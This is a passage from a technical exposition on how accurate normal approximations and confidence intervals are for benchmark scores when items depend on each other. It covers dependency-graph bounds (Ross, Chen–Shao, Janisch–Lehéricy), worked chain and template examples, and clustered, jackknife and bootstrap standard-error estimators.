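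$$d_W(W,Z)\le (D+1)^2\sum_iE|\xi_i|^3+\frac{\sqrt{28}}{\sqrt\pi}\,(D+1)^{3/2}\sqrt{\sum_iE[\xi_i^4]}.$$

Ross's own formula has $D$ in place of $D+1$ and keeps the standard deviation of the total outside the sums. The theorem requires finite fourth moments, which scores between 0 and 1 always have.

The factor $(D+1)^2$ appears because multiplying out $|\xi_i|Y_i^2$ gives at most $(D+1)^2$ products of three contributions. The expected absolute value of each product is at most the mean of the three contributions' absolute third moments.

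The factor $(D+1)^{3/2}$ comes from the variance of $T$. $T$ contains at most $n(D+1)$ products $\xi_i\xi_j$, and two products can be correlated only if an item in one equals or neighbours an item in the other. Each product can therefore be correlated with at most $4(D+1)^2$ products, including itself, so $\operatorname{Var}(T)\le4(D+1)^3\sum_iE[\xi_i^4]$. Ross's looser count gives 14 in place of 4, hence the $\sqrt{28}$. Using 4 reduces the constant in the second term from 2.99 to $2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.60$, the value in the lecture notes *MA884 L9* (2025).

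Ross states the theorem for dependency neighbourhoods (LD1), which restrict only single scores, but the variance step also needs pairs of scores to be independent of distant pairs. Suppose an evaluator asks many yes/no questions in two formats. The system answers each question by tossing a coin and repeats that answer in the second format. With probability one half, a faulty script has swapped every "yes" and "no" in the answer key for the second format. Any single score is independent of all the scores on other questions, so LD1 holds with neighbourhoods of two items, and the theorem's bound would shrink to zero as questions are added. However, if the key was swapped, the system gets each question right in one format and wrong in the other, so $T$ is 0 and the average is exactly 50%. Otherwise $T$ is 2. Because the average is exactly 50% at least half the time, its distribution does not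 approach a normal one. The two scores on any one question together show whether the key was swapped, and so give information about the scores on every other question. A true dependency graph would therefore need edges between questions, and with such a graph Ross's theorem is correct.

### The argument on a chain

In the chain from the previous section, each item requires the system to compare two consecutive passages, so $D=2$. Suppose there are 1,000 items on 1,001 passages. The system interprets each passage correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and gets an item right exactly when it interprets both passages correctly. Its expected accuracy is 64%, and neighbouring items have a correlation of 4/9. The design effect is 1.89, which raises the standard error from 1.52 to 2.09 percentage points.

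Item 5 uses passages 5 and 6, and its neighbourhood is items 4, 5 and 6. Removing these leaves items 1 to 3, which use passages 1 to 4, and items 7 to 1,000, which use passages 7 to 1,001. None of them uses passage 5 or 6, so the rest of the sum is independent of item 5. The same holds all along the chain, and

$$T=\sum_i\xi_i^2+2\sum_i\xi_i\xi_{i+1}.$$

The squares contribute 0.53 to the mean of $T$, and the neighbouring products contribute 0.47. The i.i.d. interval accounts only for the squares.

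For this chain, the third-moment term is about 0.062. The standard deviation of $T$ is about 0.029, so the second term, which is 0.80 times that, is at most 0.024. The Wasserstein distance from normality is at most the sum of the two terms, 0.086. An evaluator who estimated the variance from the neighbourhoods would typically get the standard error right to within 1.5%.

Ross's theorem gives a weaker bound of 0.42 for the same chain because it treats all three scores in a neighbourhood as if they reached their extremes together and uses the looser count for $T$. Ross recommends calculating the two intermediate terms directly where possible, which makes the bound five times smaller here. The actual distance is about 0.012, mostly because the number of correct answers is a whole number, while a normal variable can take any value.

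### Why converting to Kolmogorov distance costs a square root

Coverage is a probability, so the relevant measure is the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of $W$ and $Z$. If this distance is $\delta$, the probability that $W$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96 differs from 95% by at most $2\delta$. The Wasserstein distance does not control this gap directly, because it compares expectations of functions with limited slope, and the function that equals 1 up to $x$ and 0 beyond it drops suddenly at $x$.

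Ross gets around this by replacing the drop with a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a short width $\varepsilon$. The slope of the ramp is $1/\varepsilon$, so its averages under $W$ and $Z$ differ by at most $d_W/\varepsilon$. Replacing the drop with the ramp adds an error of at most $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, because the normal density never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. A narrow ramp makes the first error large and a wide one makes the second large. The best width is proportional to $\sqrt{d_W}$, and it gives

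$$d_K(W,Z)\le\Bigl(\frac2\pi\Bigr)^{1/4}\sqrt{d_W(W,Z)}\approx0.89\sqrt{d_W(W,Z)}.$$

For arbitrary distributions, only the constant in the square-root bound on the Kolmogorov distance could be improved. For example, if we move all values of a standard normal variable within $\varepsilon/2$ of zero to zero, about $0.4\varepsilon$ of the probability moves, by $\varepsilon/4$ on average, so the Wasserstein distance is about $0.1\varepsilon^2$. The cumulative distribution function now jumps at zero, and the Kolmogorov distance is about $0.2\varepsilon$, which is 0.63 times the square root of the Wasserstein distance.

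The table gives both distances for the chain of 1,000 items. The Kolmogorov bounds in the first three rows come from the conversion.

| How we obtain the figure | Wasserstein distance | Kolmogorov distance |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem in Ross | at most 0.42 | at most 0.58 |
| Same theorem with the constant in *MA884 L9* | at most 0.28 | at most 0.48 |
| The two error terms, calculated for this chain | at most 0.086 | at most 0.26 |
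| Approximate actual value | 0.012 | 0.011 |

A bound of 0.26 on the Kolmogorov distance guarantees only 43% coverage, even with the true standard error, although the actual coverage is close to 95%. The classical Berry–Esseen bound on the same distance is 0.017 for 1,000 independent items with the same accuracy. The conversion also makes the bound shrink more slowly as the number of items $n$ grows. If the Wasserstein bound shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, the converted bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many items instead of four times as many.

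### From Stein to Chen and Shao

The method first appeared in Stein (1972), *A bound for the error in the normal approximation to the distribution*, which bounded the error for sums of stationary sequences, where the pattern of dependence is the same throughout the sequence. Stein's 1986 book, *Approximate Computation of Expectations*, has a theorem for variables without any such order. Each variable has its own set of related variables, and the bound contains the fluctuation of $T$ and the square root of the third-moment term. Another term in the bound accounts for slight dependence between a variable and those outside its set, and is zero when they are independent.

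Baldi and Rinott (1989), in *On Normal Approximations of Distributions in Terms of Dependency Graphs*, restated Stein's bounds in terms of a graph, which reduced the problem to drawing the graph and finding its maximum degree. Their result improved on an earlier central limit theorem by Petrovskaya and Leontovich. They applied it to counting the local maxima of a random function on a graph, which are the points with higher values than all their neighbours. Fang credits Barbour, Karoński and Ruciński with proving a Wasserstein bound for locally dependent sums in the same year.

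Baldi and Rinott used Stein's theorem directly, so their bound on probabilities had the slow rate $n^{-1/4}$. Rinott (1994), in *On normal approximation rates for certain sums of dependent random variables*, showed that the slow rate came from the proof, since Stein's theorem gives it even for independent variables, where $n^{-1/2}$ is correct. The slope of the ramp matters only if $W$ or $W-Y_i$ lands on the ramp, or if they land on opposite sides of it. Stein's calculation in effect assumed that one of these always happens. If every score must stay close to its mean, $Y_i is always small, so they happen only when $W$ is already close to the ramp, which is rare. Accounting for this gave the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for bounded variables when the degree stays bounded. Benchmark grades usually lie between 0 and 1, so the restriction to bounded variables rarely matters to an evaluator.

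Chen and Shao removed the need for bounded scores in 2004. They used a concentration inequality, which says that the probability of $W$ falling between $a$ and $b$ is at most $0.625(b-a)$ plus error terms that are small when the dependence is local. This prevents probability from concentrating at one point, as it did at zero in the example above, so the square root is no longer necessary. Their bounds need only moments of the scores, and one of the error terms is again $E|T-1|$. They also proved non-uniform bounds, in which the error shrinks further into the tails, so they are useful for confidence levels well above 95%.

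In place of the Taylor approximation, their proof uses an exact identity,

$$E[Wf(W)]=E\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}f'(W+t)\,\hat K(t)\,dt,$$

where $\hat K$ is a random function whose integral is $T$. Chen, Röllin and Xia (2020), in *Palm theory, random measures and Stein couplings*, observed that the most general of the 2004 bounds follows from this identity alone. It therefore also holds for variables without local dependence, as long as someone can find a suitable $\hat K$.

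Some of Chen and Shao's error terms also keep the neighbourhood sums $Y_i$ instead of replacing them with powers of $D$. They show the benefit with Erickson's sequence, in which most scores come in pairs whose deviations from the mean cancel. A benchmark that pairs each statement with its negation behaves this way if the system always accepts both or rejects both, because it then gets exactly one of the two right. The variance of the total in Erickson's sequence grows only like $\sqrt n$, so a bound that adds up separate third moments, as Ross's does, grows without limit. The bound with $Y_i$ shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the correct rate for this sequence, because $Y_i$ is zero for every item in a cancelling pair.

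For a general dependency graph, Chen and Shao replace the neighbourhood sums with powers of the degree. Their bound for scores with finite third moments contains $D^{10}$. Later work, including papers by Janisch and Lehéricy and by Cai and colleagues, has greatly reduced this power.

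## How much overlap between items do the theorems allow?

For scores within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, Janisch and Lehéricy give an error bound with explicit constants. Let $v=ns$ be the standard deviation of the total score. If every score $X_i$ stays within a distance $L$ of some constant $c_i$, then

$$d_K\le\max\left\{68.5\,\frac{(D+1)^2\sum_iE|X_i-c_i|^3}{v^3},\;\;22.88\,\frac{L(D+1)}{v}\right\}.$$

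Unlike the results in the previous section, this one comes from Fourier analysis. The constants $c_i$ are free to choose. For pass/fail items ½ is convenient, because both possible scores lie exactly ½ away from it. If the pass rate is also 50%, each item has variance ¼, the first term is always the larger one, and the bound becomes

$$d_K\le\frac{68.5\,(D+1)^2}{\text{(design effect)}^{3/2}\,\sqrt n}.$$

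For independent items, $D=0$ and the design effect is 1, so the bound is $68.5/\sqrt n$. This is 2.2 at 1,000 items. A Kolmogorov distance never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information until the benchmark has about 4,700 items.

Two other results give smaller bounds here. Janisch and Lehéricy's longer version, which uses the third central moment of the total score, drops below 1 at about 720 balanced independent items. Rinott's 1994 theorem, which *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (2025) restates with its constants, gives a bound of $26.4/\sqrt n$ for the same items, which drops below 1 at about 700.

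The constants look very large beside those for independent scores. The classical Berry–Esseen bound is

$$d_K\le C\,\frac{\sum_iE|X_i-EX_i|^3}{v^3},$$

and Shevtsova (2013), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, showed that $C=0.5583$ is enough in general and $C=0.4690$ when all the scores have the same distribution. Esseen had proved that no constant below 0.4097 can work. Whether 0.4097 itself always works for identically distributed scores is still open, but He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved that it does once the sample size passes a threshold of about $2\exp(10^{17})$. For scores with only two possible values, they note, Schulz had already proved it at every sample size. So for 1,000 balanced independent items the distance is below 0.013, which is very close to its actual value and 167 times smaller than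 2.2.

For a benchmark with 1,000 items, the numerical constant determines whether the bound is useful. Janisch and Lehéricy consider the best constant of little interest because the powers of $n$ and $D$ matter much more, which is true for a benchmark that keeps growing.

### What has to happen as the benchmark grows

The bound leads to a central limit theorem. For scores in a fixed range, Janisch and Lehéricy show that the standardised total converges to a normal variable if, as $n$ grows,

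$$\frac{D+1}{v}\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n(D+1)^2}{v^3}\to0.$$

The first ratio compares the size of the largest neighbourhood with the standard deviation of the total. When it stays large, one neighbourhood may be able to move the total by a standard deviation. The second ratio is the third-moment term. For scores between 0 and 1, $v$ is at most $n/2$, so the second condition implies the first.

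The correlations between neighbours determine how large $D$ may become. If they are strong enough that the design effect grows in proportion to $D+1$, as in clusters with a fixed intraclass correlation, the second ratio behaves like $\sqrt{(D+1)/n}$. Clusters may then grow without limit as long as each one's share of the benchmark shrinks to zero. If neighbours are barely correlated, the design effect stays near 1, and $D$ has to grow more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million items.

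Weaker correlation leads to a stricter condition because the bound depends on the graph, which doesn't record how strong the dependence is. A large $D$ allows complicated dependence like that in the consistency test, where many uncorrelated items produced a score far from normal. A high variance rules out some of this dependence, because the item scores must then mostly rise and fall together.

### Small degree, small variance

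A small $D$ is not enough to justify a normal approximation if the variance is also small. Suppose a benchmark has 499 of the cancelling pairs from the previous section and two unrelated yes/no questions on which the system guesses. In each pair, the system gets exactly one of a statement and its negation right. The maximum degree is 1, but the 998 paired items always contribute 499 points, so the score can only be 49.9%, 50.0% or 50.1%. Adding more pairs never makes the score's distribution normal, and the standard deviation of the total stays at 0.71, so $n(D+1)^2/v^3$ grows in proportion to $n$.

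The i.i.d. interval would always contain the target in this case, but it would be 22 times too wide.

With $D$ fixed, the second condition requires $v^2$ to grow faster than $n^{2/3}$. Ordinary benchmarks meet this easily, since their variance grows like $n$. But the condition is stricter than necessary. In Erickson's sequence, where most scores cancel in pairs, the variance grows only like $\sqrt n$, so the condition fails even though the total becomes normal. Janisch and Lehéricy give another example, which we can read as a benchmark of increasingly hard independent items where the system passes the $k$-th item with probability $1/k$. A million such items produce about 14 passes on average. The condition fails here too, because $n/v^3$ grows without limit. However, the full theorem uses the sum of third moments, which grows only like $\ln n$, as the variance does. Its bound therefore still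 shrinks, though very slowly, like $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$.

### A block that dominates the score

Both conditions can fail when one group of items is much larger than the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with a 50% pass rate, and 100 of them pass or fail together because they all depend on one piece of setup that the system gets right half the time. The other 900 are independent.

The block adds either 0 or 100 to the total with equal probability, so its variance is $100^2/4=2{,}500$. The 900 independent items have a combined variance of $900/4=225$. The block therefore supplies 2,500/2,725, or 92%, of the variance. The expected score is (100 + 450)/1,000 = 0.55 if the setup works and 0.45 if it fails. The remaining items move the score around these two values with a standard deviation of 0.015, so scores cluster near 0.45 and 0.55 and are almost never near the target of 0.50.

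The i.i.d. interval extends 0.031 to each side of the score. It contains 0.50 only if the other items move the score at least 0.019 back towards 0.50, which happens about one time in ten.

Using the true standard error, 5.2 percentage points, does not make the distribution normal. The 95% interval then extends 10.2 percentage points to each side and almost always contains the target, but an error bar of one standard error contains it 57% of the time, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The Kolmogorov distance from the normal distribution is about 0.17.

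The table shows how the problem grows with the size of the block when the benchmark has 1,000 items.

| Items in the block | Share of the variance | Coverage of the i.i.d. interval | Coverage of a 95% interval with the true standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 94% | 95% |
| 32 | 51% | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 72% | 64% | 98% |
| 100 | 92% | 10% | 100% |

A block of $b$ items contributes a share $b^2/(b^2+n-b)$ of the variance, which reaches one half when $b$ is about $\sqrt n$. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, a block of 32 therefore contributes about as much variance as the other 968 items together.

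Janisch and Lehéricy illustrate the sharpness of their conditions with a block of $n^{2/3}$ items. With 1,000 items, this is the block of 100 above. With a million items, the block has 10,000 items, which make up 1% of the benchmark but contribute 99% of the variance. As $n$ grows, the block's share of the benchmark approaches zero, but the score's distribution approaches that of a single coin toss. The ratio $(D+1)/v$ approaches 2 instead of 0, so the theorem does not apply. An evaluator should therefore compare the size of the largest cluster with the standard deviation of the total, not just with the number of items.

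### From the tenth power to the square

The factor $D^{10}$ in the dependency-graph theorem of Chen and Shao comes from a rough count. Their more general theorem depends on $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how many items can be reached through neighbours, neighbours of neighbours, and so on. For an arbitrary graph, they replace $\kappa$ with $D^5$. This is far larger than necessary for clusters, where the neighbours of an item's neighbours are in the same cluster, so $\kappa$ is only $D+1$.

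Cai and colleagues avoid most of the growth by using the smaller sets $A_{ij}$. When the variance is known, and counting each item as its own neighbour, their bound is

$$d_K\le C\left[(D+1)^2\sum_i\|\xi_i\|_4^3+(D+1)^{3/2}\Bigl(\sum_iE[\xi_i^4]\Bigr)^{1/2}\right],$$

where $\|\xi_i\|_4$ is the fourth root of $E[\xi_i^4]$. These are the powers in Ross's Wasserstein bound, now without the loss of a square root in the conversion to Kolmogorov distance. The constant $C$ is unspecified.

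| Result | Requirement on the scores | $D$ must grow more slowly than (weak correlation) | $D$ must grow more slowly than (strong correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Shao | finite third moments | $n^{1/20}$ | $n^{1/17}$ |
| Janisch and Lehéricy | fixed range | $n^{1/4}$ | $n$ |
| Cai and colleagues | finite fourth moments | $n^{1/4}$ | $n$ |

With a million items, $n^{1/20}$ is 2, so in practice the theorem with $D^{10}$ covers only graphs whose degree stays bounded. For pass/fail items, though, the improvement since 2004 is smaller than it looks in the table, because Rinott's 1994 bound for scores in a fixed range already had $D^2$. Cai and colleagues' result matters more for scores without a natural upper limit, such as the time a system needs to finish a task.

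Janisch and Lehéricy conjecture that the classical rate holds for dependency graphs once $(D+1)/n$ replaces $1/n$. For scores with finite third moments, this would mean

$$d_K\le\frac{C}{\xi^3}\sqrt{\frac{D+1}{n}},$$

where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how close the variance comes to the largest value that the graph and the moments permit. For balanced pass/fail items, $\xi^2$ is the design effect divided by $D+1$.

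Clusters of identical scores show why $(D+1)/n$ is the natural quantity. If all $D+1$ items in each cluster have the same score, the benchmark contains only $n/(D+1)$ separate observations. Esseen's lower bound for that many independent scores then applies, so no general bound can shrink faster than $\sqrt{(D+1)/n}$. For balanced pass/fail items, the theorem with the constant 68.5 already has the conjectured form.

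The open question concerns scores with finite third moments but no fixed range. For these, Janisch and Lehéricy proved only a rate of $((D+1)/n)^{1/8}$ when $\xi$ stays fixed, so halving the error takes 256 times as many items. They wrote in 2023 that the conjecture was out of reach for both their technique and Stein's method. Cai and colleagues have since reached the conjectured scaling with Stein's method, but they assume finite fourth moments.

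### A benchmark with 100 templates

Consider 1,000 items made from 100 templates with ten variants each. The pass rate is 50% and the intraclass correlation is 0.74, a value that researchers have measured for real templates. The maximum degree is 9, and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66. The variance of the total is 1,000 × 0.25 × 7.66 = 1,915, so $v=43.8$, and Janisch and Lehéricy's first term is

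$$68.5\times\frac{10^2\times125}{43.8^3}\approx10.$$

This gives no information.

But the templates are independent of each other, so the evaluator can add up the scores within each template first and treat the benchmark as 100 independent totals. Each total $T_k$ has mean 5 and variance 19.15, and it never lies more than 5 from its mean. Its third absolute moment is therefore at most 5 × 19.15 = 95.75, and the classical bound becomes

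$$0.5583\times\frac{100\times95.75}{43.8^3}\approx0.064.$$

If the evaluator drew all the templates in the same way, the totals have the same distribution, so Shevtsova's smaller constant applies and lowers this to 0.054.

| Method | Upper limit on the Kolmogorov distance |
|---|---|
| Chen and Shao, with $(D+1)^{10}$ | 1.1 billion |
| Chen and Shao, with the actual neighbourhood sizes | 11 |
| Janisch and Lehéricy | 10 |
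| Rinott | 3.6 |
| Ross's Wasserstein bound, converted | 0.66 |
| Totals within templates, constant 0.5583 | 0.064 |
| Totals within templates, constant 0.4690 | 0.054 |

If the template totals are symmetric around 5 and can take any whole value from 0 to 10, the actual distance is about 0.005. It would be 0.040 if all ten variants always passed or failed together, because the score could then change only in steps of one percentage point. A theorem that uses only the number of templates must also cover this case.

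Nearly all of the difference between 10 and 0.064 comes from the constants 68.5 and 0.5583. The remaining factor of 1.3 arises because the general bound assumes that the scores in a template always reach their extremes together.

The chain of passages is a single connected component, so it can't be split into separate clusters to sum within. With 1,000 items, Janisch and Lehéricy's bound for the chain is about 8, and the bound converted from Ross's theorem is 0.58. The converted bound shrinks more slowly as items are added, but it stays smaller until the chain has tens of millions of items.

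### What a distance of 0.064 means for coverage

The coverage of a two-sided interval can differ from its nominal level by up to twice the Kolmogorov distance. That distance is at most 0.064 for the template benchmark, so a nominal 95% interval that uses the true standard error has at least 82% coverage. Using the constant 0.4690 in the bound raises this minimum to 84%.

The actual error is usually much smaller, partly because errors from skewness cancel. *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) compares the probability of a large error in one direction with its normal approximation. For locally dependent scores in a fixed range, the leading correction multiplies the normal probability of exceeding $x$ by $\exp(\Gamma_3x^3/6)$, where $\Gamma_3$ is the skewness of the total. In the chain, the skewness is −0.015. At $x=1.96$, the correction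 makes the upper tail about 2% smaller and the lower tail about 2% larger than a normal tail, so the two changes nearly cancel in a two-sided interval. At $x=3.29$, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence, the corrections are about 9%. Skewness corrections matter most for one-sided claims, such as that a failure rate is below some limit.

### Rates and guarantees

As a benchmark grows under the same design, the error in the normal approximation shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt n$, provided that $D$ stays bounded and the variance grows like $n$. This is good evidence that drawing items from independent templates or a long chain of passages does not by itself keep the average score from being nearly normal. The rate alone does not give the error at 1,000 items.

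Liu and Austern (2022), in *Wasserstein-p Bounds in the Central Limit Theorem under Weak Dependence*, point out that a central limit theorem is asymptotic, so valid inference from a finite sample requires a measure of the distance from normality. Their main bound for local dependence has an unspecified constant and holds only for sample sizes above an unspecified threshold. The constants are also unspecified in Liu and colleagues' tail approximation and in Cai and colleagues' bound.

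A finite-sample guarantee needs an explicit constant, a valid graph or set of clusters, a limit on the third moments relative to the variance, and a wider interval. If the evaluator knows $v$ and replaces 1.96 with a larger number $z$, coverage is at least $2\Phi(z)-1-2\delta$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\delta$ is the bound on the Kolmogorov distance. No value of $z$ guarantees 95% coverage unless $\delta$ is below 0.025, which requires more than about 460 templates like those in the example, even with the constant 0.4690. With about 1,840 templates, $\delta$ is 0.0125 and $z=2.24$ is enough, which makes the interval 14% wider than with 1.96.

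Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, build intervals of this kind that don't require knowing the variance. They widen the usual normal interval just enough to guarantee coverage at every sample size, and the extra width becomes negligible as the sample grows. Their method requires independent, identically distributed observations, so an evaluator would apply it to the template averages and not to the items. It also requires a limit on the kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. For a single pass/fail item, the kurtosis is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 98 at a pass rate of 1%, so any such limit excludes pass rates too close to 0 or 1. They prove that some restriction is unavoidable, because if the pass rate may be anything between 0 and 1, no method can both guarantee 95% coverage at every sample size and have coverage that approaches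 95% uniformly over all pass rates.

An evaluator can also give up the normal approximation. *Graph Cascades* (2026), a paper on machine learning with graphs, includes a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependency graphs. For scores between 0 and 1 with total $S$,

$$P\bigl(|S-E[S]|\ge t\bigr)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{(D+1)n}\right).$$

The proof colours the items so that no two neighbours share a colour, which takes at most $D+1$ colours. Items of one colour are independent, so the ordinary inequality applies to each colour, and Hölder's inequality combines the results. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a margin of error of 0.136 for the template benchmark, compared with 0.086 for the normal interval with the true standard error. The evaluator would need about 250 templates instead of 100 to reduce the guaranteed margin to 0.086. The guarantee holds at every sample size and doesn't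 depend on the variance, whereas the normal interval's margin depends on $v$, which the evaluator would have to estimate from the scores.

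## How is the standard error estimated when items depend on each other?

An evaluator usually has to estimate the standard error from one run of a benchmark. The spread of the scores is enough if the items are independent, but if they depend on each other, the evaluator also needs the covariances. A single run provides only one product of scores for each pair of items, which is almost useless for estimating that pair's covariance. But the variance of the average depends only on the sum of all the covariances, and the errors in many products largely average out.

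### The clustered standard error

When items fall into clusters, the evaluator subtracts the average score from every score, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares the totals:

$$\widehat{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(X_i-\bar X)\Bigr)^2.$$

Suppose a system answers three questions on each of four passages and gets 6 of the 12 right, so every score's deviation from the mean is 0.5 or −0.5.

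| Passage | Scores | Sum of deviations | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 5, so the estimated variance is 5/144 and the standard error is 18.6 percentage points. Squaring the 12 deviations separately gives a sum of 3 and a standard error of 14.4 points, which is the i.i.d. standard error apart from a small correction. The estimated design effect is 5/3, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0.33.

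Expanding each square gives the squared deviations plus the products of deviations for every pair of scores within the cluster. Miller writes the formula as the i.i.d. variance plus these cross-products and describes it as a sliding scale. At one end, the scores within a cluster are unrelated and the cross-products roughly cancel. At the other end, the scores are identical. To compare two systems on the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the difference between their scores on each question.

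### From clusters to any graph

For a general dependency graph, the evaluator can use the neighbourhood variance estimator, which adds up the products over neighbourhoods instead of clusters:

$$\widehat{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_i}(X_i-\bar X)(X_j-\bar X).$$

For separate clusters, this is the same formula as before. Suppose instead that the 12 scores in the table, read from left to right and top to bottom, came from a chain in which each item depends only on the one before and the one after. The squared deviations still add up to 3. Of the 11 neighbouring pairs, eight have equal scores and contribute 0.25 each, and three have different scores and contribute −0.25 each, for a sum of 1.25. Each pair appears twice in the formula, so the total is 3 + 2 × 1.25 = 5.5 and the standard error is 19.5 points.

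A more realistic case is a chain of 400 items with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours. Its design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 399/400, or about 1.6. If the system gets 70% of the items right, the squared deviations add up to 400 × 0.21 = 84. The products of the 399 neighbouring pairs' deviations add up to about 25, and this sum is counted twice. The total is about 134, and dividing its square root by 400 gives a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.3 points from the i.i.d. formula. An i.i.d. interval on this chain would have about 88% coverage.

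The variance estimate differs from run to run. If scores on this chain were normally distributed, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 11% of the true variance, so the estimated standard error would usually be within 5 or 6% of the true value.

### Negative and zero estimates

A clustered variance estimate is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, but the graph version can be. For example, if the scores on a chain of 12 items alternate between 1 and 0, the squared deviations from the mean sum to 3. The 11 products of neighbouring deviations are each −0.25 and are counted twice, so they contribute −5.5. The total is −2.5, which has no real square root.

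A negative estimate would practically never occur on the 400-item chain, but it is common on dense graphs with weakly correlated items. In the consistency test with 45 wordings, the estimate is negative whenever the "yes" and "no" answers split 22 to 23 or 21 to 24. If each answer is a fair coin toss, that happens in 45% of runs.

Cai and colleagues' formula replaces a negative variance estimate with zero. This is convenient for a theorem, but it would shrink the evaluator's interval to a single point. On a chain, it is better to cut the items into long blocks and treat each block as a cluster. Cutting the 400-item chain into 20 blocks of 20 ignores only the 19 edges between blocks. The clustered formula then accounts for a design effect of 1.57 instead of 1.60, and its variance estimate is never negative.

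On a complete graph, as with a single cluster, the estimated standard error is always zero.

Zero is the extreme case of a bias that affects every graph. The evaluator measures deviations from the observed average, which has itself moved towards the scores. If all items have the same expected score and the same number of neighbours, $D$, the estimated variance is on average

$$\left(1-\frac{D+1}{n}\right)\times\text{the true variance}.$$

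The estimate is less than 1% too small on the 400-item chain and 10% too small with ten equal clusters. Dividing by the factor in brackets removes the bias, except on the complete graph, where the factor is zero.

### A theorem for the estimated standard error

The error bounds for known variance do not quite apply to an actual interval, since the evaluator divides by an estimate. Cai and colleagues also prove a bound for this case. They show that

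$$\sup_z\left|P\!\left(\frac{\bar X-E\bar X}{\widehat{SE}}\le z\right)-\Phi(z)\right|\le C\lambda B,$$

where $B$ is the expression in square brackets in their bound for known variance. Their variance estimate agrees with the graph formula above when all neighbourhoods have the same size. The only new factor is

$$\lambda=(D+1)\,\frac{\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\sum_iX_i\bigr)}=\frac{D+1}{\text{design effect}}.$$

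Here $\lambda$ is the ratio of the largest variance that the graph permits to the variance that the scores actually have. It is at least 1, because the design effect can't exceed $D+1$, and it equals 1 for independent items. It is 1.3 for 100 templates with ten variants each and an intraclass correlation of 0.74, and 1.9 for the 400-item chain. For clusters with intraclass correlation $\rho$, it never exceeds $1/\rho$, whatever the cluster size. In these cases, estimating the variance makes little difference to the bound.

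In the consistency test, the items are uncorrelated, so the design effect is 1 and $\lambda$ is 87. If neighbours are barely correlated, the bound for pass/fail items grows like $(D+1)^3/\sqrt n$. For the bound to shrink to zero, the degree has to grow more slowly than $n^{1/6}$, compared with $n^{1/4}$ when the variance is known. For a million items, $n^{1/6}$ is 10 and $n^{1/4}$ is about 32. Zhang's earlier bound, from 2024, contained roughly the fifteenth power of the degree in the same situation, so the new theorem covers far more graphs. But the constant $C$ is unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give the coverage of the interval for any particular benchmark.

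### Few clusters

With few clusters, the estimated variance is too small on average and varies a lot from run to run, and both problems lower coverage. *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference* (Sasaki and Wang, 2022) describes the downward bias as well known. For an average over $G$ clusters of equal size, multiplying the estimated variance by $G/(G-1)$ removes this bias. To allow for the variation, evaluators can replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. If the clusters have the same size and their total scores are normally distributed, the two corrections together give exactly 95% coverage.

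| Clusters | Coverage with 1.96 and no correction | t value | Increase in width from both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 | 22% |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 | 10% |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 | 4% |
| 100 | 95% | 1.98 | 2% |

The number of items doesn't appear in the table. A benchmark with 10,000 questions on ten documents belongs in the second row.

Using the t value assumes that the cluster totals are normally distributed. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, discuss a proof that the t distribution is right for a few large clusters. The proof requires a central limit theorem to hold within each cluster, and they point out that it fails when all members of a cluster share a random effect. Items from the same template usually share one, because some templates are harder than others. Adding variants to a template brings its average score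 closer to the template's own difficulty, so the t value relies on the difficulties being roughly normal across templates.

### Unequal clusters

A large cluster pulls the average towards itself, so its deviations look smaller than they are. The factor $G/(G-1)$ corrects all clusters equally, which is too little for a large one. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two alternatives. For an average, the CR2 correction (CV₂ in their notation) divides each cluster's squared total by $1-p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of items in cluster $c$. The jackknife, or CV₃, leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how far the average moves. This is equivalent to dividing each squared total by $(1-p_c)^2$ and multiplying the final sum by $(G-1)/G$. CR2 is exactly unbiased if the items are independent with equal variances. When all clusters have the same size, both methods reduce to the factor $G/(G-1)$.

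The estimates differ considerably for the earlier benchmark with 900 independent items and a block of 100 that pass or fail together. The plain clustered estimate averages 83% of the true variance. The factor $G/(G-1)$ changes almost nothing, because the benchmark has 901 clusters. CR2 raises the figure to 91% and the jackknife raises it to 100%, but neither makes the distribution of the score normal.

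### The wild cluster bootstrap and refined critical values

The restricted wild cluster bootstrap generates a critical value from the data, so the evaluator doesn't have to look one up. It tests one candidate value of the target at a time. It subtracts the candidate from every score, sums the results within each cluster, and multiplies each cluster's total by +1 or −1 at random. Repeating the random multiplication many times shows how large the ratio of the error to its standard error tends to be if the candidate is correct. The interval contains every candidate for which the observed ratio is not among the most extreme 5%. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using this bootstrap routinely, at least as a check on the other methods.
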